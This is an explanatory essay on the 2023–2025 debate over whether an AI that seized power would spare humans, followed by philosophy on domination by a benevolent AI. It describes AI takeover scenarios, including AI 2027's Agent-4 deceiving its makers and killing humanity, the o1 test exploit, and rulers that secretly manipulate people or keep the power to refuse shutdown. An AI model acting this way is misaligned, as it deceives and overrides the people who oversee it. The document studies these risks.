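Open watching thus tends to make people feel less free. Secret watching spares them that feeling but also takes away their chance to object. A 1973 report to the American health secretary, which Müller quotes, set out five rules for keeping records about people. The first is that no system of such records may be secret. Others give people the right to find out what a record contains and to correct it, but these rights would be useless without the first rule, because people cannot ask to see a record they do not know exists.

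## Would a superintelligence keep humans, and in what form? The debate of 2023 to 2025

Tegmark's protector god and zookeeper both have a reason to keep humans alive, since they need people to protect or exhibit. A real superintelligence might have no such reason. Between 2023 and 2025, several AI researchers argued, mostly on internet forums, about whether an AI that seized power would spare anyone. They often failed to distinguish three questions: whether humans would survive, whether the survivors would still be recognisably human, and whether they would be free.

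### An AI that does not care

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI considered an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It could burn plants and animals for energy, which would help with almost any goal. If it instead surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. Soares also thought that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, and that the AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever.

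People who hope a superintelligence would spare humans often point out that humans haven't exterminated cows. Soares answered that humans can't yet turn cows into anything more useful. When cars arrived, the number of horses fell sharply, and many of those that remain are alive because people like them. An AI would likewise keep humans if it enjoyed having them around more than anything else it could make from their atoms, but Soares didn't think anyone knew how to build such an AI.

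### What sparing people would cost

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied under the post that Soares had left out the quantities. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would give an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. Sparing people would set the AI back mainly by delaying it, since it would have to build its industry more carefully to keep Earth habitable. Distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that starts later gets fewer of them. But Christiano thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year, so the AI would lose almost nothing.

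A trillionth of the Sun's output would give people roughly twenty times as much energy as they use now. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and a trillionth of that is 380 terawatts. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply in 2025 was a little over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts.

| What the AI leaves for people | Terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
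|---|---|---|
| Enough to run eight billion human bodies | 0.8 | 2 quadrillionths |
| Humanity's present energy use | 19 | A twentieth of a trillionth |
| Twenty times humanity's present energy use | 380 | A trillionth |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | About 170,000 | Just under half a billionth |

With 380 terawatts, people could live well in heated, artificially lit cities. But that is about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth receives, so the oceans would freeze and most wild plants and animals would die. Keeping the planet as it is would take several hundred times more energy than keeping its people comfortable, though still less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

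Yudkowsky accepted this arithmetic but denied that it made anyone safer. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he compared Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. He argued that Arnault would hardly miss $77 but would give it away only if he wanted to, and that the same was true of an AI and Earth's sunlight. The comparison refutes the claim that people are safe just because the solar system is large, but Christiano's argument relied on the AI caring slightly about people.

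He thought slight concern was quite likely. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on many things, such as protecting landscapes and honouring gods that most people don't believe in. If an AI's preferences were as messy as people's, some might well favour the civilisation that made it. In a later exchange with Soares, he added that humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and that they spend more than a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures. One example is weak evidence, but he thought it made Soares's confidence hard to justify. The example isn't entirely reassuring, since people spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them.

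Yudkowsky also had to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. He pointed to a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. It searched the surrounding system, found a second fault, and used it to start the program and make it output the answer. Yudkowsky argued that training AI on ever harder problems produces such persistence, and that a company whose AI settled for one solar panel in the woods would consider that AI a failure and build another. Persisting at a set task is quite different from wanting unlimited energy, but if many companies build superintelligences, one that wants unlimited energy could be enough to take all the sunlight.

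### Why Christiano still expected deaths

Christiano nevertheless put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was war between powerful AIs, because in a war even a short delay can do a side great harm.

Suppose two AIs control equally large robot economies, each doubling every four weeks. One loses a week by building around cities, while the other bulldozes them. If they then grow at the same rate, the AI that bulldozed the cities stays about 19% larger, and the other ends up with 46% of everything instead of 50%. By building around the cities, it gives up four percentage points, or about 40 billion times a trillionth of the total. An AI that cared only very slightly about people would not give up that much.

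A weaker AI might kill many people during the takeover itself, either to carry out threats it had made to get them to back down or because it had no other sure way to stop them fighting back. An AI might also have preferences that conflict with human survival. It might want Earth in particular as a data centre, be too impatient to wait a month, or dislike people. Christiano thought all of these likelier than the case Soares had described, in which the AI doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources.

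Ryan Greenblatt, who had joined the 2023 discussion, later estimated the probability of each cause in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guessed that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive in about 85% of cases, but that this motive would sometimes fail to save them, for example because rival AIs were racing. He put the chance of extinction at 15% from industrial growth, 4% from AIs that actively wanted to kill or transform people, and 5% from the takeover itself, or roughly 25% altogether. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die on average. These estimates imply an expected death toll of about half of humanity (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51).

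Greenblatt called these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the result depends heavily on the 85% estimate, which is not based on a measurement. One reader accepted the outline of the argument but put the chance of even a slight motive to spare people at 10 to 15% at most, also without a measurement. Greenblatt believed that an all-powerful AI with no such motive would end up killing everyone, so the reader's figure makes extinction by far the most likely outcome.

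Soares and Yudkowsky were more confident than either. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came with online answers to readers' questions. In one of these, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they wrote that extinction was overwhelmingly more likely than survival. They compared the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, perhaps paralysed from the neck down, but nobody would mention that as a reason to drink.

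### Trade and bargaining

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if it got something in return. Economists have long known that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. From this, some people conclude that a superintelligence would always have a reason to trade with humans.

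Yudkowsky replied that this rule, comparative advantage, assumes that both sides go on existing. Suppose the land and sunlight that support one person would let an AI make goods worth 100 to it, while the person can make goods worth 5. The AI gains by buying those goods as long as the person is there, but it gains more by taking the land.

Other bargains involve third parties, such as aliens the AI might one day meet who would trade something to have humans alive. Soares agreed that the AI might plausibly store people's brain patterns to sell to such aliens. People might then wake up in an alien zoo, on terms set by the AI and the aliens.

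Christiano also thought an AI might be kind in case it was being tested. A civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could run simulations in which other AIs wrongly believed they had conquered the world, and reward those that treated the conquered well. Suppose an AI thinks there is one chance in a million that it is in such a simulation, and that mercy would mean giving up a billionth of what it stands to gain from conquest. Mercy is then worthwhile if the reward is greater than a thousandth of that gain. Such bargains are a form of acausal trade, in which each side acts on a prediction of the other without ever communicating. Soares found one version of the idea "mumbojumbo". Greenblatt gave such bargains some weight but thought it would be insane to depend on them.

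An AI that spared people for any of these reasons would be doing so in exchange for something from another party. It would only have to treat them as well as that party required, which might mean giving them freedom if the party cared about freedom, or might mean only keeping them alive.

### People the AI would rather have

Christiano and Soares disagreed partly about what counts as survival. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". He expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans, which he counted as killing people. Greenblatt likewise counted people as dead if an AI rewired their brains without their consent to make them approve of it.

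Soares and Yudkowsky developed the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another of the online answers. They wrote that even people who love nature would probably change it if they could, perhaps by removing the mosquitoes that kill children or giving an anaesthetic to animals that parasites eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would have other preferences too, and would probably alter humans to suit them. For example, an AI that liked having people around but slightly disliked noise, quarrels and waste might prefer small people who seldom spoke and always agreed.

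The comparison with mosquitoes has a weakness, because a mosquito can't object. Christiano argued that ordinary kindness includes trying something else when the creatures you are helping hate what you are doing. Respecting other people's preferences usually involves some respect for their independence. He didn't think an AI would need a perfect theory of human wishes to avoid doing things that people regard as no better than murder.

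Soares replied that people's wishes are inconsistent, so an AI could lead them somewhere terrible through steps they accepted. In an invented example, a man named Tom asks the AI to cure his insomnia, and it does. He then asks it to ease his grief for his wife, stop his jealousy of his brother and make his work less frustrating. After thirty such changes he sleeps well, misses nobody and has no ambitions. He agreed to every change, but he would have refused if the AI had shown him the final result at the start. It is debatable whether he is still Tom. Christiano could answer that a kind AI would have shown him that result before making any changes.

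Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

The online answer by Soares and Yudkowsky also lists ways an AI might care slightly about "free people getting what they want" and still ruin their lives. Most are perverse instantiations in Bostrom's sense. The AI might grant every wish that took only a little energy, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might isolate people so that each could ruin only their own life. It might satisfy their spite as readily as their love. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous. It might also copy everyone's brain into a simulated world and leave them alone there, where the first person to master the controls would rule as dictator until the stars went out.

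Two of their examples would leave people much better off than these. In one, the AI governs forever by the values of the 2020s, when the training of such systems began in earnest. Many people alive now would find that comfortable, but it would let one generation's values bind all later generations, which Yudkowsky had objected to in 2004.

In the other scenario, the AI lets humanity change but secretly steers the change over thousands of years, so that people gradually become what it likes. Each generation might resemble its parents and believe its opinions were its own. Nobody could identify the year in which people stopped being recognisably human, and if the change were slow enough, nobody would have a reason to resist it. This would be manipulation, even though the AI would not need to lie about who was in charge.

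Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The list shows that "caring a little" can mean many things, most of them bad, but not that the bad ones are likely, because an AI wouldn't pick a meaning at random. An AI that had learned from human writing would have met many discussions of consent and of wishes that go wrong. Soares and Yudkowsky don't deny that it would understand these things, but they doubt that it would care about them in the right way. They also think such concern would mostly not survive once an AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

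### Corgis and caretakers

*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story, describes what an AI might make in place of people. In its "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI called Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its makers. Agent-4 designs a more powerful successor that is loyal to Agent-4. In 2029, that successor and its Chinese rival secretly agree to hand over control to a single AI that serves them both.

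For a while, most diseases are curable, poverty is gone, and people without work receive a luxurious income. Everyone knows the AI could overpower them, but they trust it more with every week that it doesn't. The AI is only waiting until it is sure to win. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the rest.

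By 2035 laboratories and data centres cover the Earth. Among them are engineered creatures that differ from humans as corgis differ from wolves. They sit in imitation offices all day, reading reports of the AI's progress and excitedly approving of everything. The story's only explanation is that this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. That fits its training, which rewarded it for work that its overseers approved of.

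If asked how free they felt, these creatures might answer enthusiastically, but the people they resemble are dead. The robots scanned their victims' brains, and the scans are stored with the human genome. If running such a scan would bring a person back, which philosophers dispute, the AI could still restore humanity, but nobody is left who could ask it to.

In *Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025), a forum essay signed A. Nobody, the survivors have changed less, and the superintelligence keeps them as a backup workforce. A solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse might disable its machines but leave people unharmed, and people are good at improvising repairs. It would keep as few of them as possible, because each one needs food and supervision and might rebel.

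The AI would want its caretakers to be happy, because contented people who owed it all their comforts would have little reason to revolt and a strong reason to repair it. The essay argues that the AI would rely on upbringing rather than drugs or genetic changes, which could damage the ingenuity for which it kept them. After a few generations, nobody would remember another way of life or be able to imagine one. In this world, which the essay calls "Garden of Eden 2.0", the caretakers would have light work and no hunger, war or disease.

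The plan is not entirely consistent, because the essay later describes people biologically disposed to obey, which brings back the danger of breeding out their ingenuity. One commenter argued that the caretakers may rebel if the AI controls them too little and become useless in an emergency if it controls them too much. The essay identifies children as the plan's weakest point. The AI could use drugs to dull the wish for children, or grant permission to have them by merit or lottery, but people who lost the lottery might resent it for the rest of their lives.

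A. Nobody admits to "grasping at straws" to find a reason for humans to survive, and does not really believe in any of this. An AI able to run such a society could probably build better backups, such as sealed and shielded machines. The scenario depends on Butler's old hope that machines would look after people because they needed them, so it fails if machines stop needing people.

The case is still useful because it combines open keeping with manipulation. The caretakers know what rules them, and they remain human enough to fall in love, solve problems and want children. But the AI has arranged their upbringing so that they never wish for anything it doesn't supply, and they might not see the point of asking whether they are free. Like an islander born on the reserve, they would fail Christman's test of autonomy because they never had another option to weigh.

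### The price of freedom

Even the more hopeful writers in this debate did not promise that survivors would have any power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human data might give AIs about as much concern for humanity as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would want to keep the octopuses from dying out or suffering if doing so took almost no resources and carried no risk. Such concern could keep humanity alive indefinitely without ever giving it back control of its future.

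The condition about safety limits freedom more than the condition about cost does. Soares had argued that people are dangerous to an AI because they might build a rival. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human, using a modest amount of energy compared with what people's own bodies use. This is a good answer to the claim that the AI would have to kill everyone, but it would mean closer supervision than any government has ever managed, for as long as people were able to build computers.

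An AI with a slight respect for human wishes might let people choose their own spouses, religions and governments, since it could do so without giving up any galaxies. Soares and Yudkowsky would still regard such a life as a tragedy, because humanity would be in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars. Shulman thought most people care much more about whether they and their families live than about who gets the distant galaxies.

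An AI that let people overrule it could lose everything it wanted, because they might switch it off, change its goals or build its replacement. The argument that keeping people takes few resources gives a slightly caring AI a reason to feed them, and perhaps to let them run their own towns, but no reason to obey them.

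## Are well-treated people free if they can be overruled, and is feeling free enough?

A superintelligence might spare people, feed them well and intend to continue, while keeping the power to overrule them. Many researchers in "friendly AI", who try to ensure that future machines care about human welfare, would count this outcome as a success. In a short paper published online in 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that even a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master, and that anyone who expects such a machine should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He started from Minsky's remark that computers might keep people as pets. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but can withdraw that freedom at any time.

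### Pettit's conditions and a kind machine

Sparrow relied on Philip Pettit's account of domination as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in someone else's choices. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interference as removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Deception and manipulation therefore count as interference. A power is arbitrary if nobody checks it, even if its holder uses it sensibly. The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as moving house, managing your own affairs and associating with whom you like.

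Suppose a woman named Irene lives under a kindly machine. She wants to leave her husband, move to the coast and publish an attack on the machine's housing policy. The machine could close the coast road or show her only gloomy reports about seaside towns, and nobody could stop or punish it. It doesn't interfere, and Irene does everything she planned. She still meets Pettit's three conditions for being dominated, because she acted with the machine's permission, even though she never asked for it.

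Sparrow thought that people who knew their comfort depended on a machine would have a reason to pander to it, much as dogs and cats work to please their owners. He thought they would also find it harder to plan, since they would have to consider how the machine might react.

### Kindness, obedience and fixed motives

One reply to Sparrow is that a friendly machine would interfere only when this was good for people. He answered that a dictator who acts only in people's interests is still a dictator. Pettit holds that people subject to a power are free only if they can effectively contest its decisions by their own judgement of their interests. He does accept some restrictions that people welcome, and Hamilton cites Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking up the drink. But the alcoholic can normally ask for the key back or find another friend, while Irene could do neither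 if she decided that the machine's help had become a burden.

A more modest machine might find out what people want and then do it, like a civil service. Sparrow replied that a free people's government must listen to reasons and must also be answerable to citizens who reject its reasons, because they can overthrow it as a last resort. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt. If a town voted every year for thirty years on whether to keep its old hospital, and the machine carried out every decision, the town would still have had its way only because the machine was willing.

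Sparrow's standard is very demanding in this case. The townspeople get what they vote for, and few real towns have had thirty years of such reliable government. Voters in the arranged democracy have no influence, because a hidden machine decides the results in advance. A republican can admit that the town is much better off and still call it unfree, but many people would call it free enough.

The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine that could never want to harm anyone. He distinguished a machine that never would turn on people from one that never could. A machine that merely will not want to still has the power, and people still depend on its wishes. Pettit similarly distinguishes being under a power that somebody already has from facing the possibility that somebody will acquire one. A neighbour who holds a key to your house has power over you now, while a stranger who might one day copy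 the key does not. If the chance that a friendly machine will ever abuse its power were one in a billion, the danger would be negligible, but on Pettit's view people would still have a separate complaint about the power itself.

This argument would not apply to a machine that could not want to interfere. Sparrow doubted that anyone could build those limits into a superintelligence, and he feared that fixing its motives would make any mistake in them permanent. He also questioned whether something unable to form certain desires would be an agent at all. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, finds this last doubt unconvincing because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

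If the machine is not an agent, it may not be able to dominate anyone. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion, and is not made harsher by hunger, as a human judge might be. They add that citizens must be able to control the people who run it, or it will simply transmit its makers' will. A superintelligence that makes plans and pursues goals looks much more like an agent than a program that assesses loans does. But if it lacked a will, its rules were fixed, and its makers were dead, there might be no domination under Pettit's theory, which requires somebody who is able to interfere. Yet people would be unable to change a single law, and anyone who objected would have to appeal to something other than domination, such as the value of governing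 themselves.

### Why reform would not help

When an institution dominates people, republicans usually want to reform it by rewriting its mandate, replacing its officials or strengthening the bodies that oversee it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this remedy "loses its target" when domination comes from a gap in ability, because no particular institution is at fault.

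The paper argues from a fairly favorable example. Its superintelligence tries to do its job and handles only one area, such as checking that states keep to their treaties. Human governments must regularly reauthorise it and may suspend or dissolve it. Similar rules mostly work for central banks, because legislators and their economists can tell whether inflation is on target and can change the bank's mandate. But people might have the legal right to switch off a superintelligence and still be unable to judge when they should, or to make sure that the switch worked.

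A large enough gap in ability would also weaken the usual safeguards all at once, because openness, explanation and dismissal all depend on somebody being able to judge an institution's work independently. When somebody can, one safeguard can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank can be secretive, for example, but still have to explain itself to a committee that understands the subject, and politicians can replace its governor if the explanation is poor.

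This strengthens Sparrow's case by showing why a promising constitution would not answer it. The paper notes that the result might change if several superintelligences with different aims checked one another. People would then be like a small country among rival great powers, which may keep a good deal of freedom as long as the rivalry lasts. The paper also considers whether its conclusion is circular, since it judges machines by standards that democrats and republicans designed for people. It replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, largely meet the standard for accountability. That is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but it gives people who don't already care about domination no reason to do so.

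### Overruled for the right reasons

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks whether that would be so bad. He compares the machine with God. If people should not want anything to exist that could interfere in their choices and that they cannot control, they should not want God to exist either, even a perfectly good God who never intervenes. Luck goes through Sparrow's reasons and finds that each applies to God as well. Many people who do not believe in God would still like there to be one, so they must reject some part of Sparrow's argument. Luck suggests rejecting the assumption that people should want to be completely free.

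In Luck's main example, technology has made the people of the distant future rich, decadent and fearful. They decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In one version, their own superintelligence cannot act against their interests, and they destroy or enslave all other intelligent life. In the other, it can overrule them, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although people are less free in it. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have under a ruler that steps in only when it is right to do so.

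Family life offers some support for Luck's view. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive children of good care and intimacy. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children.

The alien example shows that freedom from domination is not the only thing worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the republican tradition as treating domination as the primary political evil, and a person can reasonably think that exterminating whole civilisations is worse. But the example leaves out a third future, in which people might have kept courts, opposition parties and a free press able to stop the attack. The comparison with parents also leaves out that neighbours and courts can intervene against a cruel parent, and that children outgrow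 their parents' authority.

Luck and Sparrow are closer than their titles suggest. Luck is not particularly confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and Sparrow allows that people might have reason to accept being pets in some circumstances. They disagree about whether the loss of freedom would be a serious objection to a ruler that really was good. Nobody could establish beforehand whether it was good, and people could not remove it if they had been wrong.

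### What well-treated people would lose

Some writers on AI risk doubt that people would have to lose anything important. They imagine a future in which people receive less than 1% of the world's income but still have a high standard of living, because the world has become much richer. They object to calling this "disempowerment" when the same word is also used for perpetual poverty and oppression.

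In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales clarifies the dispute by separating three kinds of loss. He defines domination as machines having illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food, form friendships or find worthwhile things to do. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

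Power over somebody can be legitimate. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who tells players how to train and where to play. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say the coach disempowers them. A friendly superintelligence might resemble the coach if people had agreed to its rule. But players can leave the team, and the club can dismiss the coach.

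People can suffer one of these losses and escape another. The islanders on the invented reserve are hardly incapacitated, but they are thoroughly disenfranchised. Bales describes a larger version, in which people run a flourishing society on most of the Earth while machines use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, and thinks the answer depends partly on whether the machines' civilisation is a good one. It might also matter whether the machines already exist. If they do, and have moral rights of their own, it could be just for them to have more influence than people, but that would not make it wise to create them.

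Bales also notes that a machine could influence civilisation by shaping people's beliefs and preferences. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, since people would still make the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar issues. The protector god fits this description fairly well.

The hopeful view is strongest for individuals. If eight billion people shared all influence over the future equally, each would have one eight-billionth of it, so no individual could lose much. But when a whole nation loses the vote, its people also lose the ability to decide together, which no single voter ever had.

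The philosopher Sean Donahue explains why that might matter even when the machine decides better. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, which Stone summarises, he argues that rule by those who know best would deny peoples the opportunity for collective moral achievement. If a machine had abolished slavery everywhere in 1700, the result would have been better than what happened, but the abolitionists would never have had the chance to win the argument. The enslaved would surely have preferred not to wait for that, so achieving something together cannot always matter more than getting it done.

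The present evidence suggests that even well-treated people would lose something. They could still build good lives, but they could no longer protect those lives or take part in larger decisions. How much this matters depends on how long the good treatment lasts and how much people value ruling themselves, and Bales deliberately leaves that question of value open.

### The eyeball test and a ruler nobody can see

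Pettit suggests that people are secure enough to count as free if they can look one another in the eye without any reason for fear or deference. Sparrow used this "eyeball test" as a guide to recognizing domination, assuming that people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships. An employee who laughs too loudly at the boss's jokes, for example, probably knows they do it because the boss has power over them. People openly ruled by a superintelligence would clearly fail the test, because none of them could feel like its equal.

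But this assumption fails when the ruler is hidden. The protector god's subjects look one another in the eye, speak their minds and fear nobody. If the test measures how people feel, they pass it, even though the god controls what happens to their country and could ruin any of them at any time.

Pettit's 2026 paper avoids this result by testing whether people have good reason to fear another's power, whether or not they feel any fear. A timid person may be afraid without reason, and a brave slave may defy a dangerous master. Pettit also says that people can learn afterwards that they were under somebody's power all along and were not fully free. The protector god's subjects fail this version of the test, but none of them could find that out by applying it.

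A hidden ruler could also make people misjudge public decisions. Pettit proposes that citizens who dislike a decision should have reason to think it was "tough luck" rather than a sign of hostility towards them. Suppose the government of the arranged democracy builds a prison next to Irene's new house. There was a public inquiry, the vote was close, and the other site flooded. She concludes that she was unlucky, and all the evidence she has supports this. In fact, the machine chose her street because it thought people there read too many newspapers. Haugaard and Pettit observe that arrangements often appear less open to challenge once people see them as natural. A ruler that disguised its decisions as chance would always have this advantage.

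The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit's paper disputes, holds that the basic wrong is subordination, or being someone's inferior, and that it exists only if the people involved notice the difference in power. He also holds that people can be inferior only to other people. A machine that nobody knows about would therefore subordinate no one, though the team that built it might if they kept control of it.

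Pettit answers with the example of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit thinks Nora needs laws that would protect her if Torvald's goodwill ran out. Sincere goodwill would be enough only if her inferiority were the only problem. The same reasoning applies to people ruled by a kind machine. If it rules in secret, their position is worse than Nora's, because she at least knew who had power over her.

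### Would people choose a pleasant illusion?

Someone might accept all of this and still think that feeling free is enough for a good life. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is the best-known argument against views of this kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument targets mental statism, the theory that only a person's mental states affect how well their life goes. Nozick took people's reluctance to plug into the machine as evidence against this theory.

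He also imagined a "result machine", which would bring about in the real world whatever a person's own efforts would have achieved. He thought people would still be missing something, because the machine would live their lives for them. The protector god is closer to the result machine than to the experience machine. The god's subjects really do fall in love and avoid nuclear war, but they have not earned all of these results.

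Later experiments cast doubt on what people's refusal shows. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for three versions, which differed in what students were told about their real lives.

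| What people learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were a multi-millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people strongly valued reality for its own sake, far more than half should have chosen life as a rich artist in the real world. De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has, which leads people outside the machine to stay out and many inside to stay in. In another version, he told participants only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, and the share who chose reality fell to 41%.

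In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. In a version close to Nozick's, 84% of his participants refused the machine. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Asked which life would be best for this man from then on, 55% chose the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) changed the device instead, and found that 29% of people would enter a machine but 53% would take a pill with similar effects. This suggests that some of the resistance is to tanks and electrodes.

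We can roughly estimate the status quo effect by assuming that some people always choose reality, some always choose the machine, and the rest stay wherever they are. If 84% choose reality when they start there and 54% choose it when they start in the machine, then 54% always choose reality, 16% always choose the machine, and 30% stay where they are. If we use De Brigard's figure of 41% instead of 54%, the last group grows to 43%. These figures come from studies with different participants and wording, so they show only that the effect could be substantial.

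Staying in the machine need not be irrational, though, because anyone who leaves it also leaves everyone they know. Critics of De Brigard's study pointed this out, and Weijers has suggested that a wish to keep relationships might explain most or all of the apparent bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as an explanation and mentions people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Some philosophers also object that trained thinkers judge such strange cases better than the public does.

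The experiments weaken Nozick's argument but do not establish that only feelings matter. In De Brigard's study, many people chose reality even when they knew nothing about it. The other participants' choice does not justify secret rule either, because they made it after learning the truth, which the protector god never lets anyone learn. If the god revealed itself and held a vote on whether it should continue, status quo bias would probably help it win. The same bias would help human government win a vote held before any machine took over.

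### What feeling in control does for people

Research suggests that a sense of control is good for people. In a 1976 study, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin worked with 91 residents of a nursing home in Connecticut. Residents on one floor heard a talk about their responsibility for their own lives, chose a plant to look after, and picked an evening to watch a film. Residents on another floor heard a talk about how well the staff would care for them, nurses watered their plants, and the staff chose which evening they saw the film. After three weeks, the first group said they were happier, and nurses who did not know about the experiment rated them as more active and alert.

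Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so the deaths are weak evidence. The researchers had also assigned the treatments by floor, and the floors may have differed in other ways.

People can benefit from control they never use. In experiments in the late 1960s, David Glass and Jerome Singer played loud bursts of noise to volunteers. Some had a button that would stop the noise, but the experimenters said they would prefer them not to press it. These volunteers mostly left the button alone, but afterwards they persisted longer with insoluble puzzles than people who had heard the same noise without a button. A disconnected button would presumably have helped them just as much, provided they never found out.

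Losing control can harm people. Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home, and found that residents who could choose or predict the visits did better than the others. After the study and the visits ended, the residents who had done better declined, while the others changed little. People who discovered that a hidden ruler had been running their country might suffer a similar shock, although this is a guess based on a small study of a far less important loss.

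These findings support the part of Tegmark's scenario in which a protector god that wants people to be happy lets them feel in control. People also seem to dislike obvious machine supervision, as Schlund and Zitek found. But the research is much weaker evidence about whether deceived people live well. The nursing home residents really could choose their plants, so their sense of control was largely accurate, and the volunteers had their button for less than an hour.

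Better or longer surveys of how free and satisfied people feel could not settle whether secret manipulation in itself makes them worse off. Suppose the residents of two towns had equal health, incomes and moods, but one town governed itself and a machine secretly steered the other. Residents of both would give the same answers, so researchers who measured welfare by those answers would find no difference. A hedonist would accept that result, while anyone who thinks deception is itself a loss would say the researchers had measured the wrong thing.

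### Three rulers by each standard

The main theories of freedom and welfare give quite different rankings of the zookeeper, the benevolent dictator and the protector god.

| | Zookeeper | Benevolent dictator | Protector god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative liberty | Very little | Plenty in most of private life | The most, apart from secret obstacles |
| Autonomy | People own their opinions but can do little about them | Good in private life, poor in public life | Doubtful, and worse the more it shapes people's aims |
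| Freedom from domination | None that is secure | None that is secure | None that is secure |
| Feeling free | Low | Mixed | High |
| Hedonism | Poor, unless drugs keep people happy | Very good, apart from boredom | Good, though some disease remains |
| Desire theories | Poor | Good, except for people who want power or large families | Good for everyday wishes, poor for the wish to run one's own life |
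| Objective list theories | Poor | Good for health and knowledge, poor for achievement | Better for achievement, poor for knowledge of one's situation |

Republicans would condemn all three rulers but could still say which has gone furthest. Pettit separates a state's power to keep people within its borders, to single out individuals, and to make whatever general laws it likes. The zookeeper visibly uses the first when it confines its exhibits. The protector god uses the second whenever it gives a dangerous politician a stroke. The dictator mostly uses the third, since it lets people change sectors and applies its universal rules to everybody. But all three rulers have all three powers, and no constitution limits them.

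The protector god does better than the dictator on negative liberty, because it forbids almost nothing. Anyone who measures freedom this way would also have to subtract the options the god secretly removes, such as electing the politician who had the stroke, and only the god could count them. How autonomous people are under the god depends on its methods. If it only prevents wars and weakens viruses, their aims remain their own. If it plants ideas and adjusts tastes, the dictator's subjects, despite their bracelets, may be more autonomous than the god's, because they can take their ruler into account when they decide what they want.

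Hedonists have a strong reason to prefer the dictator to the protector god. The dictator cures every disease openly, while the god has to let many patients die to protect its secret. Hedonists must weigh that suffering against the boredom and fear of people who know they live under a dictator.

Desire theorists would rate the protector god by what its subjects would want if they knew all the facts. De Brigard's participants divided almost evenly about a much more complete illusion, so the god's subjects would probably disagree too. Only those who would rather know could reasonably complain that the god had made the choice for them, but the god could not ask its subjects what they preferred without revealing itself.

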